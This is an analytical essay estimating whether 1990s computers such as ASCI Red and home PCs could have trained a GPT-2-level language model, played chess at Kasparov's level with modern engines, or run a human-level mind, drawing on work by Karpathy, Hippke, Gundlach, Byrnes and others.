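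Memory speed inside each node matters more. *The Performance of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Henry, Fay and colleagues, 1998) reports that a Pentium Pro with a peak of 200 million FLOP/s reached only 4 or 5 million when multiplying two long lists of numbers element by element, because it spent most of its time waiting for memory. Rearranging the work roughly doubled the speed.

Most of the arithmetic in training uses each number many times, as Linpack does, so Linpack is a reasonable guide. But a transformer also has steps that use each number only once or twice, such as updating the parameters. If each processor ran 1% of its operations at 5 million FLOP/s and the rest at the Linpack rate of 146 million, training would take about 28% longer, or 443 days instead of 346.

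Much of an H100's speed comes from calculating with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The Pentium Pro had no fast way to do floating-point arithmetic at such low precision, so the programmers could have used these shorter numbers to save memory but not time. Calculating at higher precision would at least have caused them fewer problems with rounding.

A run lasting a year also needs a reliable machine. Sandia National Laboratories reports that Bill Camp, a director there, later said ASCI Red had the best reliability of any supercomputer ever built. Technicians could replace nodes, disks and power supplies while the rest of the machine kept working. After a failure, the program could restart from its last saved state. The disks could write a gigabyte a second, so saving 24 GB would take under half a minute.

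Getting permission to use ASCI Red would probably have been harder. The US Department of Energy funded the machine to simulate nuclear weapons, and cabinets normally divided it into two separate systems for security. Mattson and Henry estimated that the smaller section could run by itself at about 400 billion FLOP/s. On that section alone, the January 2026 recipe would have taken more than three years.

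### Whether there was enough text

If nanochat's network has between 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters, its compute figure implies between 4 and 10 billion tokens of training text, using the 6ND formula. Ten billion tokens take up about 40 GB. ASCI Red had two disk systems of a terabyte each, so it could easily have stored the text.

Collecting the training text would have been harder. Ten billion tokens are about 7.5 billion words, or 75,000 books of 100,000 words each. The British National Corpus, a research collection completed in 1994, has only 100 million words. News archives, legal databases, online discussion groups and the early World Wide Web probably held enough English text by 1997, but its ownership was divided among many companies and nobody had assembled it for this purpose.

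Paper held far more. In a 2011 article on the world's information storage, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that all paper held 8.7 million GB in 1986, about 200,000 times what the model needs. Leitl (2011) reproduces much of the article in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, a message to a mailing list. The estimate counts every copy of the same book or newspaper, and somebody would have had to scan or type the pages. A laboratory could instead have trained the model on a smaller collection several times, though a network learns less from each repetition.

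The quality of the text also affects training time. Nanochat's contributors cut theirs from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a text collection from NVIDIA. Developers use trained models to help choose the text for such collections, and nobody had those models in 1997. OpenAI relied on people's judgement for GPT-2, collecting web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended, but Reddit didn't exist until 2005.

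If the text available in 1997 had needed three times as much training for the same result, the 346 days would have become almost three years. A visitor from 2026 could have avoided this by bringing the text along with the recipe. That would have been a substantial gift, because it would have included the results of earlier training runs on modern computers.

### What better methods are worth on an old machine

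Training a model of GPT-2's ability became about 600 times cheaper between 2019 and January 2026, according to Karpathy. By the estimates above, the arithmetic required fell by a factor of 18 to 71. The remaining factor of 8 to 33 came from a lower price for each operation. Only the reduction in arithmetic would have helped to train such a model on ASCI Red.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 published test results for models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the seven years since GPT-2, halving every 8 months would have reduced the arithmetic needed to match it by a factor of about 1,400, and halving every 14 months by a factor of 64. The GPT-2 record is therefore at the slow end of the range or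 slower still.

One possible explanation is that better methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new designs at different sizes. Their old design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, so it is roughly what a well-informed laboratory could have used on ASCI Red.

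Gundlach and colleagues first changed one feature of a small transformer at a time and measured the compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes cut that compute by less than half. They then trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and compared how quickly each improved as compute increased.

For both designs, the error above a certain floor falls as a power of the training compute C, so that error = A × C^(−a). Let A₁ and a₁ be the values for the LSTM, and A₂ and a₂ those for the transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives the extra compute that the LSTM needs:

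C₁ / C₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₁) × C₂^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues found that a₂ was larger than a₁, so the transformer's advantage grows as C₂ increases. If a₁ and a₂ were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

| Training compute | Time on ASCI Red | Saving compared with an LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 12 minutes | 7.9 times | measured, all tested changes |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2 hours | about 20 times | estimated overall progress |
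| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3 months | 20 to 50 times | an earlier study, transformer design only |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 300 years | 3,360 times | extrapolated |

So the savings of thousands of times cited in discussions of algorithmic progress apply to training runs that no 1990s computer could have finished. At the scale of ASCI Red, better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of tens, which is still enough to decide whether training GPT-2 was feasible. If an LSTM needs 20 to 50 times as much compute as a transformer to match GPT-2, the 346-day run would take 19 to 47 years. Newer methods help less on much smaller machines, which fits Karpathy's finding that attention did not help on the postal digits.

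The extrapolation extends more than five powers of ten beyond the experiments, and small errors in the exponents would change its result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues also note that researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers but have done little comparable work on LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

The modded-nanogpt contest gives some evidence that better methods can also save a lot of computation at small scale. Its entrants reduced the training arithmetic by a factor of about 30 in two years, starting from a network that was already a transformer. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's description, shows that an early record needed only 2.67 billion tokens, compared with more than 10 billion for a standard program. But the standard program was not a strong baseline, and the entrants tuned their methods for one test on one collection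 of text. Some of these methods might save much less on another task.

### Whether anyone could have found the recipe in 1997

Without the visitor, the laboratory would also have needed compute for research. If its final training run had used 9.6% of its total compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, the project would have taken about ten years instead of 346 days and finished in 2007.

That percentage is a rough estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion as that year's share of research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which put research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a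 range of $130 million to $1.2 billion.

The comparison understates how much research a laboratory with no one to copy would have needed. On the other hand, OpenAI's research spending covered several products, including a video generator, while the laboratory would have needed only one.

A search for improvements can use far more compute than the training run it improves. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes a two-week search by AI agents for better training settings. The agents tried about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. They reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. At 40% utilisation, that search would have taken ASCI Red about 470 years. It was an extreme case, because human contestants had already found most of the easy improvements and the agents were using chips that would otherwise have been idle.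 The first discoveries in a new field usually take less compute.

The best argument that the laboratory could have found the recipe is that it could have experimented on small networks. A run of 10¹⁵ FLOP would have taken ASCI Red about 12 minutes, so the machine could have done about 42,000 in a year. At that size, the full set of modern changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested already reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, which a careful researcher would notice.

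But researchers find such changes one at a time, and most reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A method that helps only at large scale may show little benefit in a 12-minute test, or even make the result worse. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute make such methods harder to discover as well as to use. A laboratory that spent a year on small experiments would therefore have had thousands of results, but no sure way to tell which would matter in a run lasting another year.

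### All the computers in the world

One supercomputer was only a tiny part of the computing available. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates the total capacity of the world's general-purpose computers by multiplying the number of machines of each kind by their speed. The table shows how long these computers would have taken to train GPT-2 if somebody could have used them all at once. It treats one instruction as one FLOP, which overstates the speed of older machines.

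| Year | Instructions a second | GPT-2 by the January 2026 recipe | With research at OpenAI's 2024 proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 37 hours | 16 days |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2½ hours | 26 hours |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2⅓ minutes | 24 minutes |

*How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) also counts chips inside other devices, such as household appliances and graphics cards. Including them multiplies the total by 2.4 in 1986 and by about 6 in 2000. AI Impacts (2016), which studies the future of AI, thought the estimates might be too high, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion that the world had enough computing capacity to train GPT-2 once.

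Almost none of the world's general-purpose computing capacity could have been used to train GPT-2. Pocket calculators supplied 41% of it in 1986, and supercomputers always supplied less than 0.5%, so all the supercomputers of 1986 combined were at most about as fast as ASCI Red. Home and office computers were idle most of the time, but to train a model together they would have had to exchange corrections after every batch. Sending one 6 GB set of corrections over a 56-kilobit modem would have taken ten days.

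Idle PCs could have run small, separate experiments, because each PC would have needed to send back only its result. A Pentium II running continuously at peak speed could complete one run of 10¹⁶ FLOP in a year. Ten thousand volunteers could have tested many ideas at that scale, if someone had known which ideas to test.

The world's computers in 2000 could not have supported research on the scale of today's leading companies. Assuming $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 bought roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All the general-purpose computers of 2000 together would have needed more than 200 years to match that.

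### Whether theory could have replaced the experiments

McCarthy's defenders can reply that people experiment when they lack a theory. Researchers who understood why transformers learn well could have worked out the training recipe on paper and used ASCI Red only for the final run. The recipe is short. Apidog puts the core of nanochat at about 500 lines of code. A researcher in 1997 would also have understood the mathematics of attention.

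Simple rules sometimes let developers skip experiments. Nanochat's contributors tuned the batch size on a small network and found that the result was wrong for a larger one. According to Mintlify's notes on the contest, they later replaced the tuned value with a rule that predicts the right batch size. But to find such rules, researchers first have to fit curves to the results of many training runs.

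Such rules can also be wrong when the experiments behind them are too small. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more training text, but it gave too much to parameters. Researchers at Google's DeepMind corrected it in 2022 after training larger networks, and later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of OpenAI's networks. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. It would have saved much less on ASCI Red, so a laboratory using that machine could have followed the wrong rule without wasting much compute or discovering the mistake.

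Researchers still cannot predict how known improvements will combine. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute each change saved separately. Multiplying those savings gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. Even with a measurement for every change, they had to train the network to find the combined saving.

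## Chess, where development and playing can be priced separately

People have been able to test McCarthy's prediction that better chess programs would need far less computation, because modern programs are small enough to run on an old PC and their results against other programs measure their strength. The compute a program uses to play is also fairly easy to separate from the compute its developers used to improve it.

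A chess program, or engine, has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search works through lines, which are sequences of possible moves and replies, and uses alpha-beta pruning to skip those that cannot affect the result. The evaluation scores how good the position at the end of each line looks. A faster computer lets the engine search more positions in the same time, and a better evaluation lets it play as well while searching fewer.

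The Elo system rates players by their results. If a player's rating is d points above an opponent's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 91%. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was rated about 2850.

### A modern engine at the speed of an old PC

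*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a free engine that volunteers develop. He ran it on a modern computer and simulated slower ones by limiting the number of positions it could search. Stockfish played about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines. Hippke then used old benchmark results to convert the number of positions into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and to estimate the year when computers reached that speed.

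Stockfish needed 68 MIPS to match Kasparov. A 100 MHz 486 from 1994 ran at about 70.

Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using speeds that people had measured for Stockfish itself on old processors. He started from a rating of 3302 on an independent list, which Stockfish 8 had earned while searching about 17.5 million positions per move. He then halved its thinking time again and again, and had each version play the next slower one. These are some of the results:

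| Positions searched per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first halving cost Stockfish only 14 points, but the last cost 335. On a very slow machine, no engine can do much.

Hippke concluded from the second experiment that a home PC could have reached Kasparov's level in 1997, three years later than his first estimate, but his measurements suggest an earlier date. By interpolation, a rating of 2850 requires searching about 83,000 positions per move. A 300 MHz Pentium II, a common processor in 1997, should search about 76,000 positions a second, so it would need just over one second per move, while Kasparov had about three minutes. The next table uses Hippke's figures to estimate the ratings at two speeds of play.

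| Processor | Positions a second | Rating at 22.5 seconds per move | Rating at 3 minutes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 2550 | 3000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 2980 | 3210 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 3250 | over 3300 |

By this estimate, even the 386 would be stronger than Kasparov at the pace of a championship match. That probably overstates its strength, because the list rates engines only against other engines, and a rating of 2850 on it may not be equivalent to a human rating of 2850. A 100-point difference between the two scales would roughly double or halve the number of positions needed.

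Memory could also be a problem on the oldest machines. Hippke wrote in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* that his first experiment had given Stockfish 1 GB, which was "almost unheard of" on a 486. Most of that memory holds positions the engine has already searched, and at roughly ten bytes each, 83,000 of them would take less than 1 MB. The program and its other tables probably need several more megabytes, which would fit on a 486 but not on many 386 PCs.

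A PDP-10 was about a tenth as fast as a 386. If somebody could write a version of Stockfish small enough for its memory, the machine could search about 18,000 positions in three minutes and play at a rating of about 2450. That is the level of a strong master, but 400 points below Kasparov. So for chess, McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s is surprisingly close to true.

Programmers in the 1990s were much further from the limits of their machines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, another of Hippke's 2021 posts, gives a rating of 2415 for Rebel 6.0, one of the strongest engines of the time, on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 would be more than 500 points stronger on a slightly slower chip, so a better program alone would have raised the rating by at least that much.

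### Deep Blue and the 1995 championship

IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that did beat Kasparov, had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. According to the Coding Horror blog post *Chess*, it searched 200 million positions a second in 1997. At that rate, it would search 36 billion in three minutes, about 430,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs for a rating of 2850.

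Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, which is 44,000 times Hippke's first estimate of 68 MIPS. The two ratios differ so much partly because nobody can say exactly how many ordinary instructions a special-purpose chip replaces. Deep Blue may also have been stronger than it needed to be, though it won the match by only 3½ to 2½. On either measure, McCarthy was right that the same standard of play could take far less computation.

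Deep Blue is an extreme comparison because IBM chose to rely on special hardware. The AI researcher Paul Christiano preferred Fritz as the comparison, since it won the 1995 world computer chess championship on an ordinary PC. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he read Hippke's data as showing that a team with modern software could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner, and that a team with modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less. By that standard, better software had mattered less than better hardware.

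The answer changes with the level of play. Christiano added that old engines cannot reach the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of modern hardware, so software looks much more important at that level. Hippke tried to measure this with Rebel 6.0, but it lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so he could not calculate a rating. He had more success comparing two versions of Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well in fast games.

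Stockfish 13 is a poor choice for testing the rescue argument, however, because it evaluates positions with a neural network, which itself took compute to train. Christiano wanted to compare only the compute that engines use while playing, so he chose Stockfish 8, which has a hand-written evaluation function. He had raised the same concern when he first asked for such experiments, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Engines contain knowledge that came from playing or analysing huge numbers of games on large computers, and he wanted to exclude any that the old engine's developers did not have the computing power to produce.

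### The neural network in later versions

Stockfish's developers added the network in August 2020, adapting a design from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains the abbreviation as "efficiently updatable neural network". The search stayed much the same, and the network took over scoring each position.

The first version had about 41,000 inputs. Each was 1 if a particular combination of a king's square and another piece's type and square was on the board, and 0 if not. The first layer turned these inputs into 256 numbers from White's point of view and 256 from Black's. Three small layers then reduced the 512 numbers to a single score.

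Nearly all of the network's 10.5 million parameters are in the first layer, and it needs very few of them at a time. Only about 30 inputs are 1 in any position, so the layer only has to add up the parameters belonging to those inputs. An ordinary move changes just two inputs, since the piece leaves one square and arrives on another. The program subtracts one set of 256 parameters and adds another, for each point of view, which takes about 1,000 operations. The small layers take another 35,000. A dense network of the same size would need 2N, or 21 million. (After a king move, the program has to add up one side's numbers from scratch, but that is still cheap.)

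Even so, the network was slower than the old evaluation. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that the engine searched only about half as many positions a second but was still at least 80 points stronger. Modern processors have instructions that handle many small whole numbers at once, which suit this network. A 486 lacks them, so the network would slow the engine much more on that machine. At two bytes per parameter, the first layer takes up 21 MB of memory, which is too much for a typical 486 but not for a 1998 PC.

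Training the network is a form of distillation. The developers take a large number of positions, have an engine search each one to some depth, and train the network to predict the result without searching. *nnue pytorch*, the documentation of the training program, mentions 16 billion positions, each scored by a search nine moves deep (counting each side's moves separately). Starting from an empty table of sums, one position takes about 50,000 operations to evaluate and three times that to train on. One pass through the data is therefore

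16 billion × 150,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations,

or half an hour on ASCI Red. Several passes would still take less than a day.

Producing the scores takes longer. If each search visits 5,000 positions, the total is 8 × 10¹³ positions. A 200 MHz Pentium Pro might search 50,000 a second, so ASCI Red's 9,072 processors could have finished in about two days. A 350 MHz Pentium II would have needed almost 30 years. The figure of 5,000 is a guess, but it would have to be a hundred times too low to put the job out of ASCI Red's reach. With the right instructions, a national laboratory in 1997 could have trained this network as well as run it.

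Later networks depend on a teacher that requires much more compute. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, was trained on over 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. For version 19, Stockfish's developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

Leela follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself for nine hours. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's first AI chips just to generate the games. At their peak speed, those chips would have performed about 1.5 × 10²² operations, which would have taken ASCI Red 350 years. Yet Hippke estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament pace, if the network fitted in memory. On that estimate, Leela is the clearest example of the rescue argument, because a 1990s PC could have beaten the world champion using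 a network that no computer of the 1990s could have trained that way.

### What it took to tune the hand-written version

Stockfish 8 has no neural network to train, but its developers still needed a great deal of computing to improve it. Its evaluation added up weighted terms for features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The rules of chess don't determine these weights, such as how many points to deduct for a doubled pawn. Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, pointed out in the same discussion as Christiano that one indirect way more compute improves a program is by helping developers refine its evaluation function.

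The developers test changes by playing games. Since 2013 they have used Fishtest, which shares the work among volunteers' computers. When a developer submits a change, each volunteer's machine downloads the versions with and without it, plays them against each other and uploads the results.

These tests need so many games because most improvements are tiny. A gain of 2 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. The average score over n games varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4/√n. For the gain to be twice as large as this,

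n = (2 × 0.4 / 0.0029)² ≈ 76,000 games.

In 2013 a change to Stockfish had to pass 16,000 fast games and then 60,000 slower ones, which could take about three months of processor time. Many machines sharing the work could finish it in days or less. Soon after Fishtest opened, its creator, Gary Linscott, reported in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that up to six computers had played over 400,000 games. Ten years later, the system could use tens of thousands of processor cores, according to Stockfish's announcement of version 16.

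Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* puts Fishtest's total by June 2026 at more than 10 billion games and 20,200 years of processor time. At a cautious estimate of a million positions a second for a modern core, ASCI Red would have needed about 45 years to do the same work. But that total includes most of the ten years since Stockfish 8, so it overstates how much Fishtest computation went into that version.

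It is better to judge the debt by how Stockfish would have played without it. Stockfish 3 dates from 2013, when Fishtest was just starting, and Hippke rates it 379 points below Stockfish 13. The gap between versions 3 and 8 must be smaller. Even if we subtract all 379 points from Stockfish 8, it could reach 2850 by searching about 1.8 million positions per move, which would take a 300 MHz Pentium II 23 seconds.

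So a home PC of 1997 could probably have matched Kasparov with a program developed almost entirely without Fishtest. This assumes that the gap in strength between versions is about the same on slow machines as on fast ones, which nobody has checked. The developers had also tested Stockfish before 2013, on fewer computers, though these were much faster than anything a chess programmer owned in the 1990s. Programmers working with the computers and ideas of their own time took until about 2005 to make a PC play better than the best humans.

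### Why other problems may be harder

Chess supports the rescue argument better than language does. An old PC could have run a champion-level program, and a large laboratory, though not a home programmer, could have supplied the computing needed to develop one. Stockfish 8 is also partly what McCarthy wanted, since people wrote and understood most of it, although they needed millions of games to choose its numerical values.

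One reason is that the rules of chess are exact. A computer can generate as many games as developers need and determine with certainty who won, so they need no outside data and can measure a tiny improvement automatically. By contrast, nobody can write down the rules for a good answer to a question in English, so the training text has to come from people, or from a larger model already trained on text from people.

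An engine can also replace stored knowledge with search, finding a good move by looking ahead. A language model cannot work out the capital of Mongolia by searching for longer, and the storage experiments described earlier suggest that such facts need a certain number of parameters whatever the method.

Computers can also play chess much better than human champions. Stockfish 8 can match Kasparov with less than 1% of its usual search. A language model that can barely hold a conversation has no such margin.

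Chess may be unusual even among games. One reply to Christiano's request used the example of Go, in which the modern engine KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering only one position per move. According to that reply, older Go engines could not reach this level even on large clusters of computers, and the improvement came mainly from hardware that made it practical to train neural networks. Go has rules as exact as those of chess, but decades of hand-written programs had not produced anything like Stockfish 8. Another reply objected more generally that chess has an unusually long record of slow, steady progress from many small tricks, which makes it easy to measure but a doubtful guide to problems solved through a single breakthrough.

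## The claim that a 286 or a 1995 home computer could run a human-level mind

Chess turned out to need far less computing than Deep Blue used, and Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects the same is true of human intelligence in general. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He made two remarks about old computers in late 2021, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

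Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing whether governments could control advanced AI as they have controlled nuclear weapons, for instance through the supply of chips. Ngo asked how much people could gain from existing hardware by improving only the algorithms. He mentioned an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement in seven years.

Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) "can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286". Intel introduced the 286 processor in 1982. He added that such a mind might have less fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know".

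Ngo explained that he meant what human researchers could achieve in a reasonable time, such as a decade, with the hardware held fixed. Yudkowsky then said he would not be surprised if, given long enough, "human ingenuity" had "asymptoted out at AGI" on a 1995 home computer. He meant that progress would level off at artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. He didn't know whether getting fairly close to that point would take more like a hundred years or a thousand.

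### A program that exists and a program that people can find

The remark about the 286 requires only that a suitable program exists and that a superintelligence could write it. The remark about the 1995 computer concerns a program that people would find themselves, after a century or more of work. Neither is a claim that anyone could have found the program in 1995, and the second suggests that nobody could have, since Ngo had asked about ten years and Yudkowsky answered in hundreds of years.

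A program can be easy to run and still very hard to find. In 1977 three cryptographers published a 129-digit number and challenged readers to find the two primes whose product it was. Volunteers found them in 1994, after months of computing on many machines. A 286 can check the answer almost instantly with one long multiplication, but nobody could have found the primes using only a 286.

Researchers who spent a century looking for Yudkowsky's program could also use the better computers built during that time. They could run millions of experiments on machines far larger than any in 1995, and only the finished program would have to fit on the old PC. His second remark therefore puts no limit on training or research compute. In this respect it differs from McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, which was also meant to explain why AI had not arrived yet.

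### Memory and video on a 286

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, raises two objections to the claim about the 286. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either of Yudkowsky's remarks.

Byrnes's own objection is that a 286 probably has too little memory. It uses 24-bit memory addresses, so it can address at most 2²⁴ bytes, or 16 MB. He suspects the world is too complicated for 16 MB of knowledge to be enough. A program can sometimes recompute a fact instead of storing it, but he thinks a 286 is probably too slow to make up for the lack of memory that way.

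Sixteen megabytes of memory would hold the plain text of about 28 books of 100,000 words each. That seems very little for a whole mind, although most people could not recite even one book. A hard disk could hold more, but reading from it would slow the program down.

The other objection, which Byrnes found in an online comment and thought plausible, is that a 286 is too slow to process live video. Suppose a camera supplies a small black-and-white picture of 320 by 240 pixels, and the program does nine multiplications and nine additions for each pixel, enough for a simple filter that finds edges. At about 20 clock cycles for each multiplication and addition together, one picture takes

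320 × 240 × 9 × 20 ≈ 13.8 million cycles,

or 1.1 seconds on a 12.5 MHz chip. A ball thrown across a room would have landed before the program had finished with the first picture.

But a program does not have to examine every pixel. If it looks at one in 16 and then concentrates on the small area where something is moving, the processing time falls to less than a tenth of a second. Human eyes similarly see sharply only near the centre of the visual field. Blind people are as intelligent as anyone else, so a mind that worked only with text could be human-level without processing any video. The memory limit is therefore the better objection, though it rests on a hunch about how much a mind has to know.

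### Byrnes's estimate for a whole mind

Byrnes was mainly interested in whether a 2023 gaming PC, rather than a 286 or a 1995 PC, could run an AGI, because governments would find it hard to keep track of hardware that ordinary people own. He required the AGI to do original science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and assumed that researchers had already spent a few years making the program efficient. He gave a 75% chance that one PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run such an AGI at human speed.

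He started from Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Brain cells send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across connections called synapses. Carlsmith multiplied three quantities, and Byrnes adopted lower values for them:

| Quantity | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes through each synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | nearer 0.1 than 1 |
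| FLOP for each spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Byrnes rejected the estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses because it seemed to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that rounded several numbers up. He chose one FLOP per spike partly because, under one theory, much of what synapses do in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, amounts to simple logical operations such as "and" and "or".

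He thought that even 10¹⁴ FLOP/s was a very conservative upper bound, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not have to imitate its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to do so on a 3,000 MHz PC, although less faithful programs had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

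For this reason Byrnes felt comfortable dividing the requirement by perhaps another 100, though he said he offered no justification for the number. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close to his upper bound even without this reduction.

Byrnes's upper bound equals Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS, if one instruction counts as one FLOP. Moravec started from the retina and Byrnes from synapses, so their agreement is some evidence for the number as an estimate of how much computation the brain does.

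They disagree much more about memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each synapse, or 100 terabytes in all, whereas Byrnes at first thought an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of learned information. He reasoned from GPT-3:

- GPT-3 could probably shrink to about 100 GB without losing much ability;
- it knows perhaps 100 times as much as any one person about the things it covers, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip, so a person's share would take about 1 GB;
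- about a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex would store about 10 GB.

As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB, and he thought that rate was probably too high.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory who was said to know at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text of those books would compress to about 3 GB. But Peek had also memorised telephone directories, which compress less well, and perhaps he stored details of the printed pages too.

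Another reader objected that the method assumes its conclusion. It works only if a 2022 language model already contains everything human-level language requires, and whether it does is the hardest part of the question.

### One second of thought on an old computer

A 1995 home computer might manage 10 million FLOP/s, a round figure between the speeds of a 486 and an early Pentium. At that speed, a mind that needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take 10 million seconds, or 116 days, to do one second of thinking. A slow 486 would take over a year, and a 75 MHz Pentium performing one operation in every clock cycle would take about 15 days.

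The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates and adds ASCI Red. The last row comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Byrnes reports that in early 2023, its users' median forecast was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | One second of thought, 1995 PC | One second of thought, ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's bound divided by 100 | 10¹² | 28 hours | 1 second |
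| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 12 days | 9 seconds |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 116 days | 1½ minutes |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 320 years | 26 hours |
| Metaculus forecast | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 950 years | 3 days |

The 1995 PC is too slow by a factor of at least 100,000 on any of these estimates. It also has too little memory. Such a PC might have had 8 MB of main memory and a disk of up to 1 GB, so storing 10 to 100 GB of knowledge would take 10 to 100 of the largest disks.

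Slow disks might matter less than expected, because a mind may use little of its memory at a time. A person can look at a painting without thinking of an old drawing that resembles it, then see the likeness as soon as a friend mentions the drawing. Byrnes infers from this that the brain doesn't search all its memories for every thought.

If Byrnes is right to remove the extra factor of 100, ASCI Red could have run a human-level mind at human speed, and its 573 GB of memory would have been enough for even the larger estimate of human knowledge. However, he did not try to justify that factor, and nobody knows what program the machine would have needed to run.

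None of these figures refutes Yudkowsky, however. An upper bound on what a mind needs is an amount of computing that would be enough, but much less might also be enough. To rule out the 1995 PC, somebody would have to show that every human-level program needs more computing than that PC could provide, and nobody has done so.

Yudkowsky also rejects the method. In the same conversation he compared it to predicting an AI's electricity consumption from the energy a person gets from food. Anyone who knows how brains and chips use energy can see that the two numbers are almost unrelated. He thinks computing requirements look comparable only because we don't yet know how either kind of intelligence works.

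Chess gives the claim some support. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano's observation that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than people do. Byrnes's rough figures are consistent with this, since a network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano was less sure about science, but he thought it conceivable that a mind no more intelligent than a crow could do science better than people if it were designed for that.

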